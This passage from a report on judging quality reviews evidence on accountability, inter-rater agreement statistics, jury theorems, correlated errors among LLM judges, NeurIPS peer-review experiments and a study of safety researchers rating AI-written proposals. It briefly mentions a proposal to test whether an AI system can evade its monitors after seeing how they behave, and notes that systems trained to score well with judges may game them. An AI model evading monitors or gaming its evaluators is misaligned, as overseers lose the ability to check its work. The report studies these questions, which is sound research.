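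Their conditions apply to quick, intuitive judgments, so a judge who reasons slowly through the evidence might do better than the conditions suggest. The conditions also require that later events show whether the judgment was right. We can't use them to identify a skilled judge of how much a promise weighs against a son's health if that question really has more than one right answer.

### When having to answer to someone helps

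When judges can't learn from outcomes that they were wrong, other people could try to correct them by making them justify their verdicts. Lerner and Tetlock's (1999) review, *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, examined when such pressure reduces bias, when it does nothing and when it makes matters worse. In an interview with Government Executive (2017), Tetlock said that most forms of accountability don't improve judgment. To benefit, people have to expect questions from an audience that they respect and whose views they don't know, and they must not feel pressure to defend what they have already said or done. *Misplaced Intuitions in Interventions to Reduce Attractiveness-Based Discrimination* adds that judges have to know before they start that they will be held accountable, and that accountability helps only if the bias comes from neglecting relevant evidence or not attending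 to how one decides. Expecting questions won't give judges the knowledge they need to spot a flaw.

In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) asked 325 people about four political issues, including the death penalty. Some participants knew that their answers would stay confidential. Others expected to justify their views to another participant, whose own views were liberal, conservative or unknown. Some wrote down their thoughts before taking a position and some afterwards.

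Participants who knew their partner's political views shifted their own stated views towards their partner's. Those who didn't know, and hadn't yet taken a position, thought in more complex and self-critical ways. Those who had already taken a position spent most of their effort defending it.

The experiment scored the complexity of people's answers by how many sides of an issue they considered and how well they connected them. A flat statement that capital punishment is barbaric scored low, while an answer that weighed the victims' point of view against the criminals' scored higher. But a more complex answer isn't necessarily more accurate, and the experiment had no correct answer on the death penalty to compare against. So it shows that a well-chosen audience makes people think harder, but not that it makes them judge better.

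Research on accountability is mixed for questions with known answers. Tetlock and Mellers cite studies in which accountable people gave better-calibrated probabilities, meaning that things they called 70% likely happened closer to 70% of the time. They also cite studies in which accountability made people more easily distracted by weak evidence or more willing to commit resources to a failing project. *Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias* found no significant benefit from holding people accountable for either their reasoning or the result when they judged moral character.

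Tetlock and Mellers warn that holding judges accountable only for their reasoning can become a ritual, with people working to convince their superiors that they have been rigorous. In a forecasting tournament, *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* found that people accountable for both their reasoning and their results were more accurate than people accountable only for their reasoning. But people can game results too. When the food company Heinz paid managers a bonus only if earnings rose every year, managers shifted the timing of shipments to produce a steady rise. An essay competition has no results to hold judges accountable for, but it can at least collect each judge's verdict before anyone learns what the chair thinks, which removes the easiest opportunity to conform.

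### Experts judging claims with hidden answers

Researchers can measure the accuracy of expert judges by including items whose answers they already know. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, did this with reports that AI systems had written after searching the scientific literature. The judges were PhD-level specialists in fields such as public health and control theory. Each proposed six research questions in an area where they had published, then picked the three resulting reports they felt most confident about. They had to decide which claims in these reports the literature supported.

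A quarter of the claims were hidden tests. For most of these, the researchers took a sentence from a report and added an error, for instance by reversing cause and effect or crediting a finding to the wrong paper. The other tests were narrow claims that the researchers had confirmed. The specialists knew there would be hidden tests and that they had to pass them to receive full pay.

The specialists judged 87 of 143 claims correctly, or 60.8%. Flipping a coin would have scored about 50%, but marking every claim "unsupported" would have scored 84%, because the researchers had planted errors in 120 of them. The specialists didn't know that, and a judge who rejects everything isn't useful. Still, they must have missed at least 33 of the 120 planted errors, even if all 87 of their correct verdicts were on claims with errors.

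The researchers needed little expertise to plant the errors because they only had to confirm that their change had made the sentence wrong. Planting an error was easier than judging whether a sentence contained one, just as writing a program that halts is easier than determining whether a given program halts.

An AI system then checked the same claims, and wherever its verdict differed from the specialist's, the specialist compared the two arguments and decided which was stronger. After three rounds, each with a better AI system, the specialists' accuracy reached 90.9%. Together, the three rounds added about half as much expert time again to the original judging. Some of the improvement may have come simply from looking at the claims again.

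Accuracy had already risen to 80.4% after one round, and Huang and colleagues give a breakdown of individual verdicts that matches this figure. Converted from percentages into claims, it looks like this:

| Before the specialist reviewed the AI system's argument | Claims | Specialist right afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64 | 64 |
| Specialist wrong, AI system right | 40 | 32 |
| Specialist right, AI system wrong | 23 | 19 |
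| Both wrong | 16 | 0 |

The specialists were good at settling disputes, and the AI system's mistakes rarely misled them. When both were wrong, nobody raised the right objection, and all 16 errors went uncorrected.

### Checking one stated flaw

These results support what is probably the best defence of the claim that judging is easier. Judging a whole piece of work may be hard, but checking a single flaw that someone else has pointed out is often easy. Checking whether a large program is secure can take weeks and still leave doubt. But if someone claims that a particular input makes it leak passwords, a programmer can try that input. The judge could therefore leave the search for flaws to critics, human or artificial, and only decide whether each criticism is correct.

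People often recognise a good answer that they couldn't have found themselves. Kahneman and Klein mention a test in which people look for one word that goes with "dive", "light" and "rocket". Few find it quickly, but everyone accepts "sky" once they hear it. Similarly, strong chess players could see why a move by Bobby Fischer or Garry Kasparov was good when someone led them through it, though they couldn't have spotted it themselves.

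Pointing out a flaw also gets people to make checks they would otherwise skip. In one puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. About half the students at the most selective American universities get the price of the ball wrong, typically by answering ten cents. The bat would then cost $1.10, and the two together $1.20. These students could find the mistake in seconds but don't think to check, and a critic only has to tell them to add up the prices.

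However, confirming flaws one at a time never shows that none are left. A proposal may have a fault that ten critics all missed, like the 16 errors above. Some flaws are also hard to check even after someone has stated them, as three examples show.

Suppose the essay on road charges contains a logical error. Its author writes that every city with a successful charge has good buses, that this city has good buses, and that a charge would therefore succeed here. A critic replies that the same reasoning would make a cat a dog, because every dog has four legs and so does the cat. Any careful reader can now see that the conclusion doesn't follow, and a judge who denied it would look foolish. Checking this flaw takes little effort, the result is accurate, and the judge is accountable for her verdict. She still has to decide how much the error matters, since the author may be able to fix it by adding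 a sentence about why buses make charges work. A dataset of rated arguments, discussed below under moral advice, tests how well this defence works in less tidy cases.

Suppose instead that the critic complains of a *dull style* and points to the third paragraph. Rereading one paragraph takes less work than judging the whole essay, but it isn't obviously more accurate. The critic can make the complaint more precise by noting that seven of the paragraph's eight sentences begin with "The city", which anyone can check by counting. But repetition can also be rousing, as it can in a speech, so two suitable readers may both count correctly and still disagree about whether the paragraph is dull.

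A *poor choice of research question* is the hardest of the three. Suppose the critic says nobody should spend three years building a lie detector for language models. If her reason is that another laboratory has already built one, the judge can look it up. If her reason is that the detector won't work on future models, the judge has to make a forecast. But the critic may accept that the detector would work and still think the researchers should do something more important. This criticism could be right even if every sentence in the proposal is true and every experiment is well designed. To check it, the judge has to estimate what the detector would be worth, what the same people would otherwise achieve in three years, and which matters more. She would have to do the same to judge the proposal without the critic's help.

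## What agreement between judges shows and what it does not

When there is no answer key to check a verdict against, people often ask a second judge and see whether the two agree. Researchers use the word "agreement" for several different statistics, none of which measures accuracy.

### Two readers and ten essays

Suppose Anna and Ben separately mark the same ten essays out of 10, and an essay needs 5 to pass.

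| Essay | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 9 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Ben | 7 | 8 | 9 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 2 |

*Raw agreement* is the share of cases in which two judges reach the same verdict. Suppose two judges each grade ten essays. Both pass essays 1 to 7 and fail essay 10, but they split on essays 8 and 9, so their raw agreement is 80%.

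That sounds better than it is, because each of them passes eight essays out of ten. If they handed out passes at random at that rate, they would both pass an essay 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and both fail it 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). They would agree on 68% of the essays without opening one. *Chance-corrected agreement*, usually Cohen's kappa (κ), measures how far they get from there towards perfect agreement:

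κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

A kappa of 0 means that the judges agree no more than chance would produce, and 1 means that they always agree.

The *intraclass correlation*, which is calculated from the marks themselves, is the share of the variation in marks that comes from differences between essays rather than between readers of the same essay. The usual measure of variation is the variance, roughly the average squared distance from the mean. The variance of the two marks for the same essay averages 1.0, and the variance of the ten essays' average marks is 3.44. Averaging two marks halves the variance due to readers, so 0.5 of the 3.44 comes from disagreement between readers and the other 2.94 from differences between essays. The intraclass correlation is therefore 2.94 / (2.94 + 1.0), or 0.75.

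The same marks therefore give 80%, 0.375 and 0.75. Kappa is low here because both disagreements are about borderline essays, and it counts a 6 against a 4 as full disagreement. That is fair if only passing matters, but can mislead otherwise. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), an LLM judge (a large language model that scores or compares pieces of work) matched human experts exactly on only 66.7% of items on a five-level scale. But 98.5% of its scores were within one level of theirs, and a version of kappa that accounts for the size of each disagreement was 0.84.

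The intraclass correlation depends heavily on which essays are included. Essay 10 is dreadful, and both readers recognise this. Without that essay, the correlation falls from 0.75 to 0.50, although neither reader has changed a mark. A funding panel that sees only proposals that passed a first cut will likewise look less reliable than if the same people judged every proposal.

An ordinary correlation between the two sets of marks has a different weakness, because it doesn't measure whether one judge is stricter than the other. If Ben lowered every mark by two, he would pass only four essays. His correlation with Anna would stay at 0.72, but the intraclass correlation would drop to 0.39. *BenGER* (2026), a test of legal reasoning in German law, reports several statistics for this reason.

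Even the correction for chance is controversial. If Anna and Ben still agreed on 80% of the essays but each passed only half of them, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.6. Readers who mostly see decent work thus get a lower kappa for the same raw agreement. *Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical Journal* used a different statistic and found that reviewers agreed substantially about which papers to accept, though not about which to reject. It questions the common view that peer review is unreliable. But it also found no association between the reviewers' recommendations and the papers' later citation counts.

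### Agreeing for the wrong reasons

*Reliability* is how consistently repeated or independent judgments of the same work give the same result. *Validity* is how closely judgments track the quality they are meant to measure. Anna and Ben may agree only because they share a bias, which would not show up in any of the statistics above. They may also disagree because Anna is marking the argument and Ben the prose, though each may be very good at judging what they mark.

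In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), LLM judges assessed how well AI systems had used software tools. Pairs of judges agreed 79.1% of the time (kappa 0.419) when they had reference answers and 92.6% of the time (kappa 0.559) when they didn't. According to the paper, agreement rose because the prompt without reference answers pushed the judges towards a narrower range of verdicts, not because they reached a genuine consensus. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, also rose, so it doesn't reveal the problem.

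*Magis-Bench* (2026), a test of how well language models do the work of a magistrate, puts more trust in agreement between judges. Four LLM judges ranked the models almost identically, with a concordance of 0.984 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, and the paper takes this as a sign that the judges were responding to real differences in quality. That may be right, but the judges could have produced the same figure if all four preferred confident legal prose to correct law.

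### What a noisy judge is worth

To connect reliability with validity, statisticians split each mark into two parts. The *shared opinion* is the average mark that a very large number of similar judges would give the work. The *noise* is whatever moves one judge's mark away from that average, such as tiredness or a personal quirk. Reliability, written *p*, is the share of the variation in single marks that comes from the shared opinion. The intraclass correlation estimates it.

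Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel (2010), in *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews*, pooled 48 studies of how much journal reviewers agree, covering 19,443 manuscripts. The average reliability of a single reviewer's rating was 0.34, and the average kappa was 0.17. Agreement was no higher in the natural sciences than in the social sciences. Larger studies found lower reliability, which suggests that small studies that find low agreement often go unpublished, so 0.34 may be too high.

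Three results show what such a reviewer can and can't do.

**A single rating's correlation with true quality is at most √*p*.** A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 means a perfect one. A rating has a correlation of √*p* with the shared opinion. If the shared opinion has a correlation of *c* with quality, the rating's correlation with quality is *c*√*p*, which can't exceed √*p* because *c* is at most 1. For the journal reviewers, the limit is √0.34, or 0.58.

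This assumes that true quality exists and that the noise is unrelated to it. These assumptions are reasonable for a reviewer drawn at random from the pool, but they can fail for a particular reviewer who notices a fatal flaw that everyone else misses. The formula treats her disagreement as noise, although it is the most valuable information the panel has.

**The average of *k* judges has reliability *kp* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*p*).** Averaging leaves the shared opinion unchanged and divides the variance of the noise by *k*. With *p* = 0.34, the average of four judges has reliability 1.36 / 2.02, or 0.67. The formula assumes that the judges are equally reliable and that their noise is independent. If they discuss the papers first, one persuasive judge can shift all the marks, which makes the average less informative than the formula implies.

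**When a judge picks the highest-scoring of *N* works, that work's expected quality exceeds the average by about *r* times the expected maximum of *N* standard normal draws**, where *r* is the correlation between the judge's scores and true quality. This gain is in standard deviations of quality. With ten works, the top score is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and each standard deviation of score predicts *r* standard deviations of quality, so the expected gain is 1.54*r*. This assumes that scores and quality have a joint normal distribution and that the works are independent draws from the same source.

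Now suppose that the reviewers' shared opinion correlates 0.5 with quality. This value is invented, but it makes it possible to put the three results together:

| Judges | Reliability of their average | Highest possible validity | Validity if the shared opinion correlates 0.5 with quality | Gain from picking the best of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
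| 20 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

A single reviewer's ratings fall far short of the usual standards of agreement, and most of the variation in them is noise. Yet the work she picks is on average 0.45 standard deviations better than a random choice, which puts it above about two thirds of the works. A noisy judge can therefore be well worth having, especially if candidates are easy to produce. The gain over a random choice is 0.63 standard deviations whether four judges each read ten candidates or one judge reads forty, and the total amount of reading is the same.

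Each additional judge helps less than the last. A perfect judge would gain 1.54, but an unlimited number of these reviewers would gain only 0.77, because averaging removes their noise but not the bias they share. If their shared opinion had nothing to do with quality, twenty of them would still have a reliability of 0.91, but their pick would be no better than a random one. If they systematically preferred worse work, adding judges would make the choice worse.

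The reliability column can be calculated from the judges' marks alone. The last two columns depend on the figure of 0.5, which has to come from independent evidence of quality, such as later results, because more marks from the same kind of judge cannot establish it. The figure may also change once developers train a system to score well with these judges, as a later section explains.

### Why a jury needs a right answer

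A famous argument for trusting large panels is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose each juror has a 60% chance of choosing the correct one of two options, independently of the others. A majority of three jurors is then right 65% of the time, a majority of nine 73%, and a majority of 101 about 98%. As the jury grows, the chance that the majority is right approaches 100%.

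The theorem assumes that one option is correct in an "objective, voter-independent sense", as Dietrich and Spiekermann put it in *Jury Theorems*. A juror's 60% is the probability that her vote matches the right answer, so it has no meaning if there is no right answer. Defining the right answer as whatever the majority chooses doesn't solve this, because a majority of any size would then be right by definition, and a larger jury would be no better than a small one.

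So the theorem can apply to whether a traffic figure is accurate or whether a lie detector will work on future models. It doesn't apply to how much a promise weighs against a son's health, if informed people can differ about that without either being wrong. Voting can still be informative in such cases. Dietrich and Spiekermann discuss the idea that each voter tries to work out what she really prefers and may get it wrong. Under plausible conditions, a large vote is then likely to find what the majority really prefers, which would help a railway company choose between two screens.

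Even when there is a right answer, jurors' errors are rarely independent. Dietrich and Spiekermann's *Jury Theorems* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021) notes that people who vote in secret and never meet can still make the same mistakes, because they share evidence, concepts and methods. In their example, an innocent defendant looks exactly like the murderer in security camera footage. Each juror who watches it will probably vote to convict, so a larger jury is *more* likely to get the case wrong. They conclude that larger groups tend to be more reliable if their members are more often competent than not across the range of cases, though no group becomes infallible just by growing.

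In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how strongly language models' errors are correlated when they act as judges. Nine models from seven families decided, for example, whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The answer key was the majority verdict of 100 people on each item. On the main set of 1,000 items, the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391. At that correlation, nine judges are worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent ones. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could never raise that number above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

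All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single model on 71.8%. Choosing models from different companies helped little, and asking them to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

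Kohli's formula has the same denominator as the one for averaging judges, but the correlation has the opposite meaning. The averaging formula treats correlation between judges' marks as a response to something real about the work. Kohli had an answer key and could see that the judges were often making the same mistake. Without a key, a correlation of 0.39 between two judges' marks could come from real features of the work or from shared mistakes. Kohli's key, the human majority's answer, is also imperfect, because some items are ambiguous and "wrong" then only means disagreeing with most people.

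### Twenty-one LLM judges

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, June 2026) is the largest study so far of how these statistics behave for LLM judges. It tested 21 models from nine providers on three sets of paired answers. MT-Bench has 2,391 pairs for which human experts said which answer they preferred or called a tie. JudgeBench has 350 pairs, each with one objectively correct answer. RewardBench has 2,981 pairs, each with a chosen and a rejected answer. The researchers also repeated many of the judgments and swapped the order of the answers, for a total of about 541,000 judgments. They suppressed step-by-step reasoning in the models that have it built in, so those models might do better in normal use.

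Raw agreement with the answer key was higher than kappa for every judge on every set. The gap averaged 38.6 percentage points on MT-Bench, 23.7 on JudgeBench and 10.2 on RewardBench. The best judge on MT-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro, agreed with the experts on 84.9% of pairs, but its kappa was only 0.51.

RewardBench shows two answers in random order, so a coin flip would agree with the key half the time. Agreement of 94.4% should therefore give a kappa of about 0.89, which is what the study found for Claude Sonnet 4. On MT-Bench, the gap between percentage agreement and kappa is too large for chance alone to explain. Norman and colleagues put chance agreement there at about one third. At that rate, 85% agreement should give a kappa of 0.78, but they report 0.48. The rest of the gap probably comes from ties, because the percentages leave out pairs that the experts called ties and kappa apparently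 includes them. Chance therefore doesn't inflate the MT-Bench scores by the full 39 points, but reporting only the percentage does make the judges look much better than they are.

On JudgeBench, where there are correct answers, kappa ranged from 0.27 to 0.88. On MT-Bench, where the answer key is people's preferences, all 21 judges scored between 0.38 and 0.51. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench. A judge can therefore match people's preferences comparatively well and still be poor at telling which answer is correct. People's preferences are also noisy, which limits how well any judge can match them.

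Repeating the judgments could be just as misleading. Qwen 3 8B was the most consistent judge on MT-Bench, with a reliability of 0.992 when it judged the same pairs again. But its verdicts also depended on the order of the two answers, which has nothing to do with their quality. When the researchers swapped the order, it changed its verdict on 19% of the MT-Bench pairs and 37% of the JudgeBench pairs.

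### Is disagreement noise or information?

Many researchers who study peer review treat disagreement between judges as a defect, as this report has so far, and they recommend more or better reviewers. Bornmann and colleagues describe a scheme in which a few highly expert readers each assess every grant proposal in their subfield. With about four readers per proposal, the reliability of their ratings of the applicants reached 0.88.

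Others think a panel that agrees too much is badly chosen. Bornmann and colleagues quote John Bailar, who considered too much agreement a sign that some reviewers are redundant, and Liv Langfeldt, who argued that low agreement may show that a panel represents a wide range of views of good research. A statistician and a surgeon may well give the same paper different marks, but the editor learns more from them than she would from two statisticians.

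*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) separates three reasons why people's ratings of the same item differ. They may interpret the question differently, or someone may have made a careless mistake. They may also see the item in the same way and think both "yes" and "no" are reasonable, but pick different ones because the form allows only one answer. Letting people tick every answer they find reasonable remedies this last problem.

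How agreement is measured affects which LLM judge a developer would choose. Guerdan and colleagues compared five commercial models at rating whether text was toxic. The usual method compares each model's ratings with a single "correct" label per item. The model selected this way performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allowed for several reasonable answers.

A panel can partly distinguish noise from information by having its members mark the same work twice. If Anna's second mark differs from her first as much as it differs from Ben's, most of their disagreement is noise, and averaging their marks will help. If Anna and Ben each give the same mark both times but still disagree with each other, their disagreement is stable, and could come from different values or just from prejudice.

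Averaging removes stable differences between judges as well as noise. Suppose one research proposal gets four marks of 6, and another gets 10, 10, 2 and 2. Both average 6. If the spread is noise, the marks give no reason to prefer either proposal. But if two reviewers value a small chance of a large advance and the other two want steady progress, the second proposal's average matches no reviewer's opinion. A foundation that can fund only one proposal then has to decide which kind of research it wants. If it can fund twenty, it can set aside some of the money for proposals that a few reviewers love and the rest would reject.

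## Research directions: how far experts agree

In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, measured how much its decisions depend on who reviews a paper. The organisers picked about a tenth of the submissions at random and had two committees judge each one separately. A committee usually had three or four reviewers, who scored the paper, and an area chair, who recommended whether to accept it.

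A finished paper should be easier to judge than a research direction, because reviewers can see whether the method worked, while someone judging a plan has to guess whether it will. If experts often disagree about papers, it would be surprising if they agreed more about plans.

### Two committees, the same papers

Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, report how the committees of 2021 judged 882 papers:

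| | Committee B accepts | Committee B rejects, or authors withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| Committee A accepts | 99 | 107 |
| Committee A rejects, or authors withdraw | 96 | 580 |

The committees disagreed on 203 papers, or 23.0%. Each accepted just under a quarter of the papers, and committees that accepted papers at random at that rate would have disagreed on 35.1%. They agreed on 77.0% of papers, compared with 64.9% expected by chance, which gives a kappa of (0.770 − 0.649) / (1 − 0.649), or about 0.35.

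The committees disagreed more about accepted papers. The other committee rejected 50.6% of the papers that one committee accepted, so about half of the accepted list would have changed if the conference had run its review again. Committees deciding at random would have rejected about 77% of them. The committees agreed more often about rejections, with the other committee accepting only 14.9% of rejected papers, partly because committees reject most papers.

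Even a kappa of 0.35 may slightly overstate the agreement. The 580 papers in the bottom right cell include 118 that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews. These count as agreement, although neither committee made a decision. Without them, the committees disagreed on 26.6% of the papers and kappa falls to about 0.31. On the other hand, some authors tried harder to persuade the committee that already liked their paper, which may have made the committees disagree more often.

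Many of the splits were close calls. Area chairs could mark a decision as one that might have gone a step higher or lower, and if such close calls count as agreement, the committees split on only 16.0% of papers. The organisers later showed the chairs involved in splits what the other committee had written, and received comments on 99 papers. The chair called the paper borderline in 48% of the responses, stood by the original decision in 45%, and thought the other committee was right in 7%. Some of these disagreements did have a right answer, because one committee had found an incorrect proof or a very similar earlier paper that the other had missed.

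The 2014 experiment was smaller but gave much the same result. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, report that the committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers (25.9%), a kappa of about 0.33. Submissions grew more than fivefold between the two experiments, so the conference's growth doesn't seem to have made its decisions noticeably more random.

Cortes and Lawrence also analysed individual reviewers' scores. After correcting for each reviewer's overall strictness, they attributed half of the remaining variation to opinions the other reviewers didn't share. They call the shared half "objective", but they point out that two committees could agree and still be wrong if both chose papers by counting references.

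If half of the variation really is shared, the formula for averaging judges predicts a correlation of 0.75 between the mean scores of two three-person committees. The actual correlation was 0.55. One possible reason is that reviewers on the same committee discuss the paper, so their scores aren't independent. The formula gives 0.55 for reviewers with a reliability of about 0.29, a little below the average of 0.34 that Bornmann and colleagues found for journals. Their average kappa across 48 studies was 0.17, about half the NeurIPS figure, but it measures agreement between single reviewers, and whole committees should agree more.

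Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment since 2021. In *The Review Lottery*, Huang (2026) instead used 134,912 public reviews from ICLR, a similar conference, and estimated that two committees would have disagreed on 20–25% of papers between 2017 and 2025. When Huang tried the method on the NeurIPS data with four reviewers per paper, it gave 21.9% where the true figure was 26.6%, so the ICLR estimate may be too low. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), which draws on reviews from 46 conferences, reports that independent reviewers agreed about which of two papers was better 61.0% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

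*APRES* (2026) reports that committees of language models disagree less than human committees, especially when the models come from the same family. But Kohli found that language models often make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

### Less agreement about the best work

NeurIPS committees also recommend a few papers for a talk or a special mention. In 2021, one committee recommended 29 of the shared papers and the other recommended 25. Only 3 papers were on both lists, and chance alone would have produced about 1.

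Of the 51 papers that at least one committee wanted to highlight, the other committee rejected 26. Each time a committee highlighted a paper, there was a 48% chance that the other rejected it. For papers accepted without a highlight, the chance was 51%. A committee's judgment that a paper was among the very best therefore predicted the other committee's decision hardly any better than an ordinary acceptance did.

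Noise alone would explain some of this, because picking out the top 3% of papers is harder than picking out the top quarter. If the committees had highlighted the papers with the highest average scores, and the scores followed a bell curve, the lists would have shared roughly 7 papers. The committees also considered whether a paper would interest a broad audience, which may be a more subjective question than whether it is good. (They had similar trouble agreeing on which papers needed an ethics review, as the section on moral advice explains.)

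Grant reviewers also agree more about weak applications than strong ones. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding for 81–82% of the weaker applications but only 33–35% of the strongest. Pairs with more expertise agreed no more often. Chance explains some of the gap, since two reviewers who reject most applications will often reject the same ones. Still, a foundation that wants the single best proposal has to choose among the applications its reviewers agree on least.

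Co-authors disagree about the quality of their own papers, even though they know them better than any reviewer does. When Beygelzimer and colleagues asked co-authors to rank the papers they had written together, the co-authors disagreed about which of two papers was better roughly a third of the time. Coin flips would disagree half the time, so the co-authors also got only about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Some of them may have favoured the paper they had worked on most, but their disagreement can't be explained by hasty reading, as reviewers' disagreement might be.

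### Reviewers who notice different things

Two reviewers can reach different verdicts without contradicting each other, because they may raise different issues. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, used a language model to break the reviews of 298 papers from the 2021 experiment into about 24,000 claims. Each paper typically had seven or eight reviewers across both committees. Together they raised 27 distinct issues, but a single reviewer raised only about a fifth of these. Most issues (81%) were mentioned by only one reviewer, and only about a third of the claims also came up in the other committee's reviews.

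So if one committee rejects a paper for a weak experiment and the other accepts it, they may not disagree about the experiment, because the second committee may never have considered it. More reviewers would help because each one raises issues that the others can then check, a benefit that averaging their scores doesn't capture.

A language model judged that the paper under review clearly refuted 18.2% of the concrete criticisms, such as a complaint that a certain comparison was missing. This figure may be too high, because the model checked the final version of each paper, and authors may have added the missing material after reading the reviews.

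Liu and colleagues then built a checklist from concerns that reviewers of the same paper tended to share, and had a language model fill it in. In a test with 20 participants, the checklist cut the error in their ranking of papers from 0.48 to 0.22. But Liu and colleagues measured error against the NeurIPS reviewers' ranking, so the checklist brought participants closer to those reviewers' opinions, and we can't tell whether it also brought them closer to the truth.

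### Grant proposals

Grant proposals are closer to research directions than finished papers are, and reviewers agree no more about proposals than about papers. *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* cites single-reviewer reliabilities of 0.19 for the sciences, 0.21 for the humanities and social sciences, and about 0.23 for medical research. If one reviewer's score has a reliability of 0.2, the average of four reviewers' scores would have a reliability of only 0.5.

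But agreement between reviewers varies by funder. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* cites intraclass correlations of 0.18 to 0.37 for nine programmes at the US National Science Foundation, and 0.38 to 0.55 for the Austrian Science Fund. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports that reviewers for a large European fellowship scheme agreed very well, even before they met to discuss the proposals, and suggests that this may be partly because the proposals were of high quality. If so, the agreement may be less useful to the funder, because reviewers who give nearly every proposal a high mark don't help it choose between them.

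It is also unclear what a funder could change to get more agreement. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and examined factors including the reviewers' experience, expertise and similarity to each other. Several were related to agreement, but most of the effects were small.

### Ten safety researchers and 135 proposals

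The most detailed evidence on research directions comes from AI safety. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) had ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, judge 135 proposals for four-month projects. Claude Opus 4.6, a language model, wrote the proposals in response to 45 questions, most of them based on real proposals for a research fellowship at the AI developer Anthropic. One proposal was to test whether an AI system can evade its monitors more easily if it has seen how they behave in practice.

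Each question came with three proposals. Four researchers independently scored each proposal from 1 (a typical language model's idea) to 5 (an experienced safety researcher's idea) and rated their own confidence as weak, medium or strong. The four then split into two pairs, and each pair discussed its disagreements and revised its scores. Reading and discussion together took about ten minutes per proposal.

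Baig and colleagues then checked how often a researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the other pair, whom she hadn't talked to. That way, a persuasive researcher could win over her partner without raising the measured agreement. Choosing at random would produce 50% agreement.

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
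| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All judgments | 53% | 49% |

The researchers' agreement across all judgments fell slightly after discussion, from 53% to 49%, and only the confident judgments did clearly better than chance. Baig and colleagues emphasise a rise from 53% to 68%, but this compares all judgments before discussion with only the confident ones after it.

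The 68% also comes from only 58 comparisons, 30 of them judged by one researcher. She agreed with the other pair 62% of the time, hardly more than the 59% for all her judgments before discussion. Everyone else who gave confident judgments also improved, some by a lot, but on only two to eight comparisons each.

If the improvement is real, discussion may have made the confident judgments more accurate. Researchers who had misread a proposal could discover the mistake and correct their scores. Averaging the partners' original scores gave only 57% agreement, so talking seems to have helped them in a way that seeing each other's scores wouldn't have.

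Discussion could also raise agreement without making anyone more accurate. The researchers came from two organisations in the same small field, so both pairs may have found the same bad argument convincing. Discussion may also favour proposals whose merits are easy to explain. A researcher who hears a good objection may keep her preference but lower her confidence from strong to medium. The "strong" group would then be left with the clearer cases, on which people would have agreed anyway.

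### How choosing clear cases raises agreement

Baig and colleagues wanted to test whether language models can judge proposals, so they needed pairs of proposals for which there was a fairly reliable answer about which was better. They kept pairs for which one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. They also compared proposals written for different questions, and used no proposal more than ten times. This left 92 pairs. Scores from researchers in the other discussion pair favoured the same proposal 77% of the time.

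Suppose researchers compare 100 pairs of research proposals. In 30 pairs, one proposal is clearly better, and the researchers agree on 90% of these. The other 70 are toss-ups, on which they agree half the time. Overall, they agree on 62 pairs (27 + 35). Removing the toss-ups raises agreement to 90%, even though the researchers' judgments haven't changed.

The selection makes sense for a test, because a model can't learn much from a question, or show much skill on it, if the official answer is effectively random. The selection also isn't circular, since the filters use only the first researcher's scores and confidence. But the 77% applies to pairs where the first researcher was confident and saw a large difference. A funder who has already rejected the weak proposals mostly chooses between similar ones, where researchers' agreement may be much closer to 50%.

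The 77% also depends on a few people and proposals. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 preferred answers, and four proposals appear ten times each. Without those four proposals, agreement is about 70%. Each "correct" answer is another researcher's preference, so the 77% measures agreement between researchers, although Baig and colleagues call it an estimate of experts' accuracy. Nobody carried out the projects to see which would have been worth more.

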